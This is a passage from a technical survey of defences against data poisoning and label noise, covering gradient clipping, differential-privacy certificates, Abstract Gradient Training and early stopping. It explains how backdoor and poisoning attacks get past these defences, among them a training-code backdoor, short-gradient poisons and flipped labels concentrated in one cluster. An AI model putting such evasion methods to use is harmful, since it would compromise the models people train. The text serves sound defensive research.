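RandEigen uses random projection inside a spectral filter, but a server can also combine random projection with an older rule. In the method that Zuo and colleagues analyse, the server projects each gradient from $d$ entries down to $k$ and runs a rule such as Krum or the geometric median on the short vectors. It then applies the weight the rule gives each worker to that worker's original gradient. The server can draw a new projection in every round to make the projection harder to exploit.

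How closely the projection preserves distances depends on $k$. With $M$ clients, an error tolerance $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $p$, Zuo and colleagues use the result that

$$k\ge\frac{18}{\epsilon^2}\left(M+2\ln\frac2p\right)$$

is enough to keep the squared length of every combination of the $M$ gradients within a factor of $1\pm\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-p$. The differences between gradients are such combinations, so a rule that depends only on distances will treat the workers in nearly the same way. The required $k$ depends on the number of clients and not on the size of the model. Projection mixes all the entries together, so it cannot be combined with the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean, which need to see each entry separately.

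Zuo and colleagues prove that projection multiplies the part of the error floor caused by attackers by at most $(1+\epsilon)/(1-\epsilon)$, and say the speed-up has almost no downside. Their experiments used 50 clients, 100 rounds and $k=4096$. For all 100 projections to succeed with 99% probability under these settings, the formula gives $\epsilon\approx0.55$, a factor of about 3.5. Measured accuracy usually changed much less than this factor might suggest, and sometimes improved. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, Krum's aggregation time fell from about 8.7 seconds to 0.2. Accuracy fell most clearly for Bulyan with 30% of clients using ALIE, from 49.7% to 42.7%.

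Projection preserves distances, so a hostile gradient that is closer to the honest ones than they are to each other will usually keep that advantage. In the TinyImageNet experiments, Krum failed to converge under inner product manipulation when 10% of clients were hostile, both with and without projection. At 30%, Bulyan and the geometric median also failed with and without projection.

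## Clipping each example's gradient, and certificates against poisoning

Spectral filters compare gradients and remove the suspicious ones. A trainer with a single untrusted dataset can instead limit how much any one example affects the model, without deciding which examples are poisoned. The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which researchers developed to protect the privacy of people in the training data. If no single example can change the model much, the model reveals little about that example, and a poisoned example can do little damage. This limit also gives a certificate, though only against a small number of poisoned examples.

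### How DP-SGD limits one example

At each step, DP-SGD computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each of the $b$ examples in the minibatch, clips each one to length $C$, and adds random noise to the sum:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\gamma}{b}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{b}\mathrm{clip}_C(g_i)+\sigma C z\right).$$

Each entry of $z$ is an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noise multiplier $\sigma$ sets how large the noise is compared with the clipping limit.

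Clipping has to come before averaging, because a single large gradient can reverse the average's direction, and shortening the average afterwards would not restore it.

Replacing one example moves the clipped sum by at most $2C$, whatever the new example contains. With $\sigma=5$, that is 0.4 standard deviations of the noise, so the effect of one example on a single step is hard to detect. Clipping without noise limits only an example's direct effect on each step. A small change to an early step moves the parameters, which changes the other examples' gradients in later steps, and these changes can grow.

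In the spam filter example, clipping alone delays the backdoor but doesn't prevent it. Without clipping, the ten poisoned messages install the backdoor at step 70. With the same learning rate and every message's gradient clipped to length 1, the backdoor starts working at step 141, and with a limit of 0.1, at step 1,414. In all three cases the filter classifies clean mail correctly after the first step, so a trainer who clips and stops after 100 steps avoids the backdoor. If training continues, the backdoor will eventually work, because no clean message counteracts the poison's effect on the code word's weight. Adding noise with $\sigma=1$ makes little difference here. With a clipping limit of 1, the noise moves that weight by about 0.01 over 141 steps, while the poison moves it by 1.

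### Gradient shaping

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, tested DP-SGD as a general defence against poisoning. They had noticed that the gradients of poisoned examples tend to be longer than those of clean ones and to point in different directions. They proposed that a defence should reduce both differences without trying to identify the poison, and called this gradient shaping. Since they were not aiming for privacy, they could use much less noise than a privacy guarantee would need.

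Their measurements already suggested that clipping has less effect on a backdoor once the model has learned it. When they retrained a clothing classifier on images with a small white square as the backdoor trigger, the poisoned gradients stood out in the early passes through the data, but the difference faded as the network learned the trigger.

The main tests used an attack that plants correctly labelled images or records to make the model misclassify one chosen target. Hong and colleagues first trained each model on clean data, then retrained it with a single poisoned example added. For each of 100 targets they tried up to 100 candidate poisons, and they counted the attack as successful if any of them worked at any point in retraining without reducing accuracy by more than 5%. Without a defence, the attack succeeded against 46.6% of targets on Purchase-100, a set of shopping records in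 100 customer classes, and 50% on CIFAR-10. The defence gave these results:

| Data and model | Attack success, clipping only | Loss of accuracy | Attack success, clipping and noise | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100, logistic regression | 9.3% | under 10% | 9.0% | under 10% |
| FashionMNIST, small neural network | 1.3% | 4% | 0% | under 10% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 21% | 48% | 21.2% | 15% |

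The accuracy losses are relative to an undefended model. FashionMNIST contains small pictures of clothing. On CIFAR-10, the hardest of the three tasks, the defence reduced accuracy the most, and a fifth of the attacks still succeeded.

Attackers who could add several poisoned examples did much better. On Purchase-100 with logistic regression, clipping alone never reduced their success rate below about 95%, though it raised the average number of examples they needed from 1.08 with a limit of 8 to 5.43 with a limit of 0.1. Adding noise with $\sigma=0.4$ reduced the success rate to 7%, but it also reduced the model's accuracy by 75%. Each clipped gradient is small, but several that point the same way add up, and noise prevents this only if it is large enough to hide much of the useful signal too.

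Hong and colleagues also tested attacks meant to reduce overall accuracy, on a classifier that separates dresses from coats. When labels were flipped at random, clipping cut the accuracy loss from 2.8% to 1.1%. Clipping did not help against a stronger attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, where the accuracy loss rose from 17.8% to 21.7% with a clipping limit of 2. In that attack, 3,970 of the 4,320 poisoned examples were copies of a single coat image. Hong and colleagues call these poisons unrealistic because they look nothing like the clean data. A filter for exact duplicates would catch most of them, but an attacker could evade it by making slightly different copies.

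This was useful early evidence that clipping makes some poisoning attacks harder. However, the attacks tested came from earlier work, and none was designed to account for clipping.

### Two attacks that break the premises

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) showed in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* that a poison can have a large effect without a long gradient, contrary to the assumption behind gradient shaping. Earlier poisons worked by making the model's error on them very large, which produces long gradients that clipping can shorten. The paper's attack instead pushes the model in a direction in which clean data varies very little. Even a short gradient in that direction has a distinctive effect, because clean examples do little to hide or cancel it.

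The attack was designed to measure privacy, so its score reflects how easily someone can tell models trained with the poison from models trained without it. The score is the logarithm of how many times more likely a telltale result is with the poison than without it, divided by the number of poisoned examples. On a two-class version of FashionMNIST, an ordinary backdoor scored at most 0.11 with clipping but no noise. The new attack scored 4.54 against a small neural network when every training run started from the same parameters. This was the highest score possible in a test with 500 runs, and it means the two groups of models were told apart every time.

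The result depends heavily on the random starting parameters. With a standard random start and a clipping limit of 1, the score fell to 0.42. The scores do not directly measure a backdoor's success rate, because a detectable effect is easier to achieve than a harmful one, but they do show that a limit on gradient length is a poor measure of an example's influence.

Gradient shaping also assumes that poison is rare. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, considered an attacker who tampers with the training code but not the dataset. Training projects often use code from many outside contributors, and the part that computes the loss is complicated and hard to test. The altered code adds a second objective, the backdoor, to the loss in every batch. Clipping can limit the influence of a few bad examples among many good ones, but here every gradient helps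 to install the backdoor.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov fine-tuned an image classifier with a clipping limit of 10 and noise of $\sigma=0.05$, which mitigated ordinary poisoning of 1% of the training data. The code attack still produced a backdoor that worked 99.15% of the time, and the model's accuracy on normal images stayed at 66%. They expect gradient shaping to work better against a version of the attack that needs less computation because it alters only some batches. For the full attack, they suggest checking the code's behaviour. The attack's extra objective requires extra passes through the model, so a trainer could detect it by comparing the sequence of computations at every step with a trusted, signed copy.

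### A certificate from privacy

DP-SGD with enough noise has a property that does not depend on what the poison looks like. Let $A(D)$ be the model that training on dataset $D$ produces, which is random because of the noise. Training is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set $O$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D')\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D)\in O]+\delta .$$

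Here $\varepsilon$ measures how much one example can matter, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for rare exceptions. To turn this into a certificate, let $O$ contain every model that fails in some way the defender cares about, such as delivering spam that contains the code word. Let $p_k$ be the probability of failure after an adversary changes $k$ examples. One change gives $p_1\le e^\varepsilon p_0+\delta$. Applying the definition again gives $p_2\le e^{2\varepsilon}p_0+(e^\varepsilon+1)\delta$, and after $k$ changes

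$$p_k\le e^{k\varepsilon}p_0+\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta .$$

This result is known as group privacy. If the chance of failure with clean data is 1% and $\delta$ is negligible, the bounds are:

| Changed examples | Chance of failure at most, $\varepsilon=1$ | Chance of failure at most, $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 20% | 1.3% |
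| 4 | 55% | 1.5% |
| 5 | no bound | 1.6% |
| 30 | no bound | 20% |

With $\varepsilon=1$ and five changes, the formula gives 148%, which rules nothing out. A more careful calculation, which also applies the definition to the chance of success at each step, gives 83%, which is hardly more useful.

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) proves a version that covers more general goals. Suppose the attacker wants to minimise a quantity that is never negative, such as the distance between the trained model and a target model. Its expected value is the integral, over all thresholds $a$, of the probability that the quantity exceeds $a$. When $\delta=0$, changing $k$ examples can shrink each of these probabilities by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$, so the same limit applies to the expected value. To cut the expected value to a hundredth, the attacker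 must therefore change at least 5 examples when $\varepsilon=1$, or 47 when $\varepsilon=0.1$. When $\delta$ is positive, as it is for DP-SGD, the theorem no longer rules out an expected value of zero if the attacker can change enough examples.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the whole dataset and the training method, as long as they cannot predict the noise. It also covers backdoors, which the convergence theorems for Byzantine workers do not, but it does not cover the attack on the loss computation, because that attack changes the training algorithm. The defender also needs to know $p_0$, the chance of failure with clean data, and cannot measure it directly if the only data available may be poisoned.

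The bound depends on the number of poisoned examples, and Souly and colleagues needed about 250 to plant a backdoor in a language model. To ensure that changing 250 examples can't raise the chance of failure from 1% to more than 20%, $\varepsilon$ would have to be at most about 0.012, even if $\delta$ were zero. A larger dataset can help, because each example appears in a smaller share of the batches and the same noise gives a smaller $\varepsilon$.

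A small $\varepsilon$ requires a lot of noise. On their two-class clothing task, Jagielski and colleagues needed $\sigma=5.02$ for $\varepsilon=1$ and $\sigma=0.73$ even for $\varepsilon=16$. Their models still reached a training accuracy of 96% to 98%, but the task was easy. Hong and colleagues used $\sigma=0.01$ to stop single poisons on the shopping data, which is far too little noise for a useful certificate, so much of the protection they measured is unproven.

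The certificate may also overstate the damage that poisoning can do. Ma and colleagues attacked two simpler private methods, which add noise either to the finished model or to the training objective. The attacks worked once they could change enough examples, but they did less damage than the theorem allows. Either the theorem is loose or the attacks were not the best possible. For DP-SGD, measurements by Jagielski and colleagues limit how loose the theorem can be. In a setting where $\varepsilon$ was proven to be at most 1, they found with 99% confidence that the true value was at least 0.17. Even a perfect estimate of $\varepsilon$ would therefore extend the 20% bound from three changed examples to only about 17.

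### Bounding every reachable parameter

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduces Abstract Gradient Training, a method that does not rely on noise. It follows an ordinary training run and keeps a lower limit $\theta^L$ and an upper limit $\theta^U$ for every parameter. At each point in training, these limits hold for every model the adversary could have produced so far. The two limits are equal at first because the starting parameters are fixed.

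Suppose the adversary can replace up to $n$ of the $b$ examples in each batch with anything at all. The method first finds limits $\delta_i^L$ and $\delta_i^U$ on the gradient of each original example, allowing for every parameter value still possible. It then assumes the worst about which examples the adversary replaces. For each parameter, the largest possible average gradient is

$$\Delta^U=\frac1b\left(\text{sum of the } b-n \text{ largest } \delta_i^U+n\kappa\right),$$

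where $\kappa$ is the clipping limit. The smallest, $\Delta^L$, uses the $b-n$ smallest values of $\delta_i^L$ and subtracts $n\kappa$. The new limits on the parameter are

$$\theta^L\leftarrow\theta^L-\gamma\Delta^U,\qquad \theta^U\leftarrow\theta^U-\gamma\Delta^L .$$

Without clipping, a replaced example could have a gradient of any size, so the limits would be infinite after one step. Lowering $\kappa$ reduces the adversary's share of the update, but it also shortens useful gradients. If the adversary can change each example only slightly, or can only flip labels, the method can bound the altered gradients directly, without clipping.

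After training, the method calculates the range of outputs the model could give on an input with any parameters within the limits. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted poisoning could have changed the prediction.

The limits tend to become much too wide as training continues. Suppose a single parameter $\theta$ starts at 1 and each of 100 examples has the loss $\theta^2/2$, so every clean gradient equals $\theta$. The adversary replaces five examples per step, $\kappa=2$, and the learning rate is 0.1. In the first step, the 95 clean gradients add up to 95 and the five poisoned gradients add between $-10$ and $10$. The average is between 0.85 and 1.05, so the new parameter is between 0.895 and 0.915.

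In the second step, the clean gradients can also be anywhere from 0.895 to 0.915, and the average gradient is between 0.750 and 0.969. The method updates the lowest parameter value with the largest average gradient and the highest value with the smallest, which gives limits of 0.798 and 0.840. But no real run can combine these values, because a parameter of 0.895 has clean gradients of 0.895, not 0.915. Gradient descent on this loss brings different runs closer together, but the calculated limits keep getting further apart. After 30 steps the limits are 3.0 apart, although the adversary can spread the parameter over a range of only 0.20.

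Large networks add other sources of error. The five most harmful examples to replace may be different for each parameter, but the method assumes that the adversary can make the worst choice for every parameter at once. The limits on each gradient are also loose. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) explains the basic technique, interval bound propagation, which passes a lower and an upper value through each layer of the network. If a neuron computes $2a-b$ and both inputs are between 0 and 1, the technique gives a range from $-1$ to $2$. If $a$ and $b$ are always equal, the true range is only 0 to 1, but the technique does not track that relationship. Sosnin and colleagues note that this error tends to grow exponentially with the depth of the network. They combine the technique with a second one that is usually tighter for deep networks, and keep the narrower limits.

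### What the reachable-parameter method has certified

The bounds therefore depend heavily on the training settings. Sosnin and colleagues found that wider or deeper networks and higher learning rates loosened them, while larger batches tightened them because poisoned examples made up a smaller share of each batch. Useful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer passes through the data than is normal in training. The bounds were also looser when there were more than two classes.

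One of their main tests used retinal scans. They trained a small convolutional network without the rarest disease class, then fine-tuned its last layers on batches of 6,000 images, half of them from that class. They assumed that an adversary could tamper only with examples from the new class. When the adversary could change only labels, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy until about 600 images per batch, or 20% of the new class, could be mislabelled. The guarantees were weaker when the adversary could replace both images and labels freely.

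The same model had little certified protection against backdoors. If the adversary could change each pixel by 0.009 at test time, the guaranteed accuracy fell below 50% even with no poisoned training data. A backdoor certificate has to cover both the training data and the altered input, so it cannot be stronger than the model's resistance to altered inputs alone.

Sosnin and colleagues also certified a small network that predicts household electricity use and the last layers of a network that steers a car. For the steering network, they bounded the error when an adversary could slightly change the steering angles recorded for a few hundred images. In both cases, the bounds weakened steadily as the adversary became stronger.

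Simulated attacks on the electricity and retina models stayed within the limits, as they must if the proof is correct. But on the electricity data, the limits were much wider than the effect of any attack. The attacks were simple and partly random, so a better one might do more damage.

On handwritten digits with flipped labels, Deep Partition Aggregation, an older method by Levine and Feizi, gave better certificates than Abstract Gradient Training throughout. It splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and lets the models vote, so a poisoned example can affect only one model. If 1,800 models vote for one digit and 1,200 for another, the adversary must corrupt at least 300 models to change the result. The version in the comparison used 3,000 models, so it needs about 3,000 times as much storage and computation to run as a single model, and the dataset must be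 large enough to divide. Abstract Gradient Training usually took less than twice as long as normal training, and it applies to a model that the trainer already intends to use.

The differential privacy certificate depends on noise that the adversary cannot predict, and it only limits the probability of failure. The certificate from Abstract Gradient Training is deterministic and holds even if the adversary knows everything, but it covers only one training run, with fixed starting parameters and a fixed order of examples.

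### Tighter bounds at a higher cost

Work from 2025 and 2026 has tried to reduce the looseness by tracking how parameters depend on each other. *Abstract Gradient Training* extends the method from separate limits on each parameter to polytopes and mixed-integer descriptions, which are more precise. A polytope can represent relationships such as $\theta_1+\theta_2\le1$, which separate limits cannot. A mixed-integer description can also include yes-or-no choices, such as whether a neuron is active or whether the adversary has changed an example. In the one-parameter example above, calculating the parameter and its gradient together would recover the true range of 0.20.

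This precision takes much more computation. Separate limits need only a few extra multiplications per step, but polytopes require the trainer to solve a set of optimisation problems at every step. Mixed-integer problems are harder still, and the time to solve them can grow exponentially with their size.

The same paper also uses the parameter limits to improve privacy. Some private systems train normally and then add noise to each prediction. The amount of noise is based on how much one training example could change any prediction on any dataset. Parameter limits can show that a particular prediction is much more stable than this worst case, so the system can add less noise to it.

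*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* removes the looseness, at least for very small models. It describes the adversary's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. The solver finds increasingly damaging attacks while proving tighter limits on the damage any attack could do. When the damage from the best attack found equals the proven limit, no attack can do more, and the certificate is exact.

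The experiments used linear models with 80 to 320 training examples and allowed the solver an hour for each problem. On a set of 100 points in two classes, the solver proved the exact effect of up to five flipped labels. With six or more, it ran out of time, but the limit it had reached by then was still a valid certificate. Earlier methods, including Abstract Gradient Training with separate limits, could not guarantee accuracy above 0% in these experiments, partly because the datasets were smaller than they usually need.

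Exact solutions also show what the best attacks look like. In one experiment, a linear model predicted diabetes progression from 320 patients' records, and the adversary could change 50 of the recorded outcomes by a limited amount. The solver found an attack that made the training loss oscillate and kept the model from converging.

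## Noisy labels: corruption that does not adapt

Certificates against poisoning have to hold for the worst examples an adversary could choose. Most wrong labels come from ordinary mistakes, such as a tired annotator's error or a caption taken from the wrong web page. These errors do not adapt to the defence, and their gradients rarely all point in the same direction, so the gradients from correctly labelled examples can outweigh them. Stopping training early can exploit this without altering any gradient.

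### Why networks learn correct labels first

Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023), in *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*, explain the effect through the gradients of single examples. Suppose a network gives a probability $f$ that an image belongs to class 1, and the label $y$ is 0 or 1. With logistic loss, the gradient on one example is $(f-y)\nabla h$, where $h$ is the score that the network converts into $f$. Similar images have similar $\nabla h$, so the gradient on a mislabelled image points roughly opposite to the gradients on similar images with correct labels.

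Suppose 20 of 100 nearly identical images of class 1 carry the label 0, and $f$ starts at 0.5. The correct labels contribute $80\times(-0.5)=-40$ times $\nabla h$ and the wrong ones contribute $+10$, so the step raises $f$ for all 100 images, including the mislabelled ones. As $f$ rises, the contribution from the correct labels shrinks and the contribution from the wrong ones grows. At $f=0.8$ they are $-16$ and $+16$, so the shared gradient vanishes. The network now classifies every image correctly. To reduce the training loss further, it has to memorise the mislabelled images, using small differences to tell them from the rest.

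### The early-stopping theorem

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, turned this picture into a guarantee. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The inputs have length 1 and form $K$ clusters of similar size. Each input is within $\varepsilon_0$ of its cluster's centre.
- All examples in a cluster have the same true label. Labels are numbers from $-1$ to $1$, and the labels of different classes differ by at least $\delta$.
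- In every cluster, at most a fraction $\rho\le\delta/8$ of the examples carry the label of another class.
- The network has one hidden layer with $k$ units and a smooth activation. Gradient descent on the squared error trains only the first layer, from a random start.

Let the rows of $C$ be the cluster centres, and let $\lambda$ measure how well the network can tell them apart. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem also requires

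$$k\gtrsim\frac{K^2\|C\|^4}{\lambda^4},\qquad \varepsilon_0\lesssim\frac{\delta\lambda^2}{K^2},$$

and it stops training after about $\|C\|^2/\lambda$ steps. With high probability, the network then gives the true class of every input within $\varepsilon_0$ of a centre, including the mislabelled training examples.

The required width depends on the number of clusters but not on the number of examples. With two classes labelled $-1$ and $1$, $\delta$ is 2, so the theorem tolerates up to 25% wrong labels in each cluster. With ten evenly spaced classes, it tolerates only 2.8%, because its class labels all lie on one line. The errors need not be random, as long as no cluster exceeds the limit.

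### How projection carries the proof

Put the network's outputs on the $n$ training examples into a vector $f$ and the given labels into $y$. The Jacobian $J$ is a matrix with one row per example, which holds the gradient of the network's output on that example. The gradient of the squared error is $J^\top(f-y)$, so a small step changes the residual $r=f-y$ to approximately

$$r\leftarrow(I-\gamma JJ^\top)\,r .$$

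Each direction in this space is a pattern of errors across the examples. The Jacobian's singular values measure how strongly the parameters can affect each pattern. Each step multiplies a pattern with singular value $s$ by $1-\gamma s^2$, so a pattern with a tenth of the singular value takes about a hundred times as long to fit.

Suppose first that all inputs in a cluster are identical. Their rows in $J$ are then identical too, and the network can only change all their outputs together. The dominant directions are therefore the patterns that are constant within each cluster. Projecting onto them with a matrix $P$ replaces every entry by its cluster's average. Write the given labels as $y=\tilde y+e$, where $\tilde y$ holds the true labels and $e$ the errors. At most a fraction $\rho$ of the errors in a cluster are nonzero, and none is larger than 2, so

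$$|(Pe)_i|\le2\rho .$$

The rest of the error, $(I-P)e$, has no effect on training because $J^\top(I-P)e=0$. The outputs converge to $\tilde y+Pe$. After enough steps they are within $4\rho$ of the true labels, and half of this bound allows for unfinished training. If $\rho\le\delta/8$, then $4\rho\le\delta/2$, so the class label nearest each output is the true one.

This projection acts on label errors across examples, whereas clipping and conflict projection act on gradients in parameter space. Repetition in the data produces this projection, so the trainer does not have to compute it.

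When the inputs in a cluster are identical, the network never memorises the errors, so there is no need to stop early. When they differ slightly, $J^\top(I-P)e$ is small but not zero, and the network slowly begins to fit the errors. Li and colleagues bound how far this training run can drift from the one with identical inputs before the stopping time. They also prove that the weights must move a distance of at least order $\delta/\varepsilon_0$ to fit two inputs that are within $\varepsilon_0$ of each other and have labels $\delta$ apart.

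### When stopping early helps in practice

The assumption of a few dominant directions has some support. Li and colleagues found that only 10 to 20 singular values exceeded a tenth of the largest for a network with about 270,000 parameters, using 10,000 images of aeroplanes and cars. They also replaced half of the training labels for handwritten digits with random ones. With early stopping, the network still gave the true label for nearly all the training images.

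The clustering assumption is harder to defend because, as Liu and colleagues point out, it requires several clean examples very close to each mislabelled one, and real datasets often lack such examples. Mirzasoleiman, Cao and Leskovec (2020) write in *Coresets for Robust Training of Neural Networks against Noisy Labels* that the theory needs unrealistically wide networks, and that early stopping works in practice only when up to about 20% of labels are wrong. Their method repeatedly selects and trains on examples whose gradients are typical of many others.

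Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, proved a similar result without requiring the weights to stay near their starting values. In their model, a two-layer network first fits all the clean examples and predicts the true classes of the mislabelled ones. Later it memorises some of the wrong labels, and its test error rises to at least half the smaller of the two classes' flip rates. However, their test inputs reuse random patterns from the training images, which makes memorisation especially harmful to test accuracy.

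Memorisation does not always do visible harm. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled photographs of cats and dogs and 1,400 photographs of cars with random cat or dog labels. Smaller and shallower networks became worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorised the cars. Larger and deeper ones reached their best test accuracy after memorising every car, so stopping early brought no visible benefit. The pattern was similar when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová derived an exact boundary between the two behaviours for kernel models, which learn with fixed features, but do not know why deep networks behave this way.

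Early stopping also requires choosing when to stop. The theorem's stopping time depends on unknown constants, and the alternative of monitoring accuracy on held-out examples needs clean labels. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) proposes Label Wave, a method for choosing the stopping time without clean labels.

### Why ordinary clipping is not enough

*Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) proved that clipping gives no general protection against wrong labels, even though it limits the influence of any single example. Consider a linear classifier with score $\theta\cdot x$, labels $y=\pm1$ and a convex loss $\phi(m)$ that depends on the margin $m=y\,\theta\cdot x$. The gradient on one example is $\phi'(m)\,y\,x$. Clipping it caps the slope $\phi'$, which is equivalent to replacing the loss by a straight line beyond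 some point, giving a Huberised loss. The line rises without limit at a constant slope, so the gradient from a mislabelled example stays at its maximum clipped size however strongly the model disagrees with the label.

For any clipping limit, they prove that there is a dataset which a linear classifier could separate perfectly, but on which random label flips reduce the best clipped classifier to guessing. The formal result caps the slope of the loss, which is the same as clipping the gradient when all inputs have equal length. The proof uses a construction by Long and Servedio, and a small version of it shows the problem. The true label is $+1$ for every example below, so $\theta=(1,0)$ would classify them all correctly. After 20% of the labels in each group flip, minimising the logistic loss gives these scores:

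| Share of examples | Input | Score without clipping | Score with gradients clipped to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | $(1,\,0)$ | $+1.49$ | $+2.14$ |
| 1/4 | $(0.02,\,0.1)$ | $+0.71$ | $+0.71$ |
| 1/2 | $(0.02,\,-0.02)$ | $-0.11$ | $-0.09$ |

Both classifiers get half of the examples wrong. The mislabelled copies of $(1,0)$ stop the first weight from growing large enough to classify the other two groups. The second weight then grows to fit the middle group, which worsens the fit to the last one. Clipping to 0.05 would prevent this failure on this dataset, but that limit would also fail if the last two inputs were moved closer to zero.

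Menon and colleagues instead clip only part of the gradient. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to an example's label. The standard cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$, whose slope $-1/p$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. Capping that slope at $\tau>1$ gives the partially Huberised loss

$$\ell(p)=\begin{cases}-\tau p+\log\tau+1 & \text{if } p\le1/\tau,\\ -\log p & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

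This loss never exceeds $1+\log\tau$. With two classes, the gradient with respect to the score has size $1-p$ under cross-entropy, but $\tau p(1-p)$ under the new loss when $p\le1/\tau$. With $\tau=10$ and $p=0.01$, it falls from 0.99 to 0.099. In this range, the lower the probability the model gives a label, the less that label affects training. The drawback is that a correct label on an unusual example also loses influence.

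Their robustness theorem concerns symmetric noise, in which every label is equally likely to change to any other class. The best classifier for clean data then has at most a constant excess loss on the noisy data. This is a weak statement, because the loss itself is bounded. The experiments are more persuasive. They give these test accuracies:

| Dataset | Flip probability | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with clipping | Partially Huberised |
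|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 20% | 97.7% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 60% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 72.4% | 68.7% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 40.6% | 44.2% | 72.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 49.7% | 20.6% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 11.4% | 9.0% | 18.5% |

The clipping column may understate how well clipping can work, because the limit was 0.1 throughout and a looser one might have done better. On CIFAR-100, this limit cut accuracy from 66.6% to 28.8% even with clean labels. Generalised cross-entropy, an older robust loss, beat the new loss on CIFAR-100, with 29.9% accuracy at the highest noise rate. Applying the same partial Huberisation to it raised its accuracy to 31.5%.

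Real labelling errors are often not symmetric, since people confuse some images more than others. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2022) clips the network's output scores instead of its gradients. On CIFAR-10 with image-dependent label errors, this raised accuracy from 68.36% to 86.60%.

### OrthoGrad

OrthoGrad removes the part of each gradient that is parallel to the current weights $w$:

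$$g_\perp=g-\frac{g\cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w .$$

Mai (2026), in *Orthogonal Gradient Constraints Shape Noisy-Label Memorization Dynamics*, tested whether removing the gradient's component along the weights reduces memorisation of noisy labels. The hypothesis was that the weights point in directions that training has already reinforced, and that removing this component prevents further reinforcement. The method rescales the remaining gradient, $g_\perp$, to the original gradient's length and passes it to the Adam optimiser.

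The main experiment used only 500 handwritten digits, 30% of them wrongly labelled, with 400 passes through the data and five random seeds. For a small convolutional network, OrthoGrad raised test accuracy from 52.2% to 69.0%. Accuracy on the noisy training labels fell from 96.8% to 71.2%, and the network fitted fewer of the wrong labels. A small fully connected network improved less, from 64.0% to 67.7%.

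The benefit did not carry over reliably to a harder task. Mai trained ResNet-18, a larger image classifier, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with 20% wrong labels. OrthoGrad changed how memorisation progressed in some runs, but the network eventually memorised the wrong labels with or without it.

Mai's measurements suggest that one reason is how little the projection removed. With 500 digits, the gradient had a clear component along the weights, but with 48,000 it was already almost perpendicular to them. A result in *OrthoGrad Improves Neural Calibration* (Hedges, 2025) suggests a more basic limit. Without the rescaling step, the method converges to a point where the remaining gradient is parallel to the weights. In a network where scaling the weights only scales the outputs, following that gradient could change the model's confidence but not its predicted classes. OrthoGrad therefore restricts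 changes in the weights' length, but their direction can still change to fit the wrong labels.

Mai did not systematically compare OrthoGrad with early stopping or weight decay, a common method that shrinks the weights during training. These simpler methods may therefore produce the same gains on digits.

### All the wrong labels in one cluster

The early-stopping theorem limits the wrong labels in each cluster, so an adversary would do best to concentrate them. Take 10,000 examples in 100 equal clusters, with identical inputs in each cluster and two classes labelled $-1$ and $1$. The theorem allows 25 wrong labels per cluster, or 2,500 in total. If the adversary changes 51 labels, all in one cluster whose true label is $1$, the average label there becomes $(49-51)/100=-0.02$. The network's output on that cluster converges to this value, so it misclassifies the whole cluster even though only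 0.51% of all labels are wrong.

This attack violates the theorem's assumption, so the theorem remains true, but the mechanism behind it now helps the adversary. The projection keeps the average error and discards the differences between the 49 correct labels and the rest. Stopping early does not help, because the average error lies in the dominant directions, which the network learns first. The other 99 clusters still converge to their true labels, so overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point.

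Random errors are much less dangerous. At an error rate of 20%, about nine of the 100 clusters would have more than 25 wrong labels, which violates the theorem's condition. But in this idealised case the network classifies a cluster correctly with up to 49 wrong labels, and the chance that any cluster reaches 51 is less than one in a million.

Attacks on real data cause the same local damage. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes an adversary who adds wrongly labelled examples from one subpopulation, which harms predictions for that group while leaving the rest largely unaffected. In one experiment in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020), such an attack reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on the chosen group to 2.8%. The attack was less effective against larger groups.

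The other defences help little once most labels in a cluster are wrong. A model that has learned the majority label gives the correct labels low probability, so the partially Huberised loss would reduce their influence. Selecting examples with typical gradients would also favour the wrong labels. The defender needs outside information, such as trusted labels for that cluster.

Cluster size also matters. In the spam filter, the ten poisoned messages form a cluster in which every label is wrong, yet a trainer who stops before step 70 avoids the backdoor. The theorem assumes clusters of similar size, but ten messages among 1,000 contribute little to the average gradient, so the filter learns them slowly. It would learn ten correctly labelled messages of a rare kind just as slowly, so stopping early would also leave it unable to recognise that kind.

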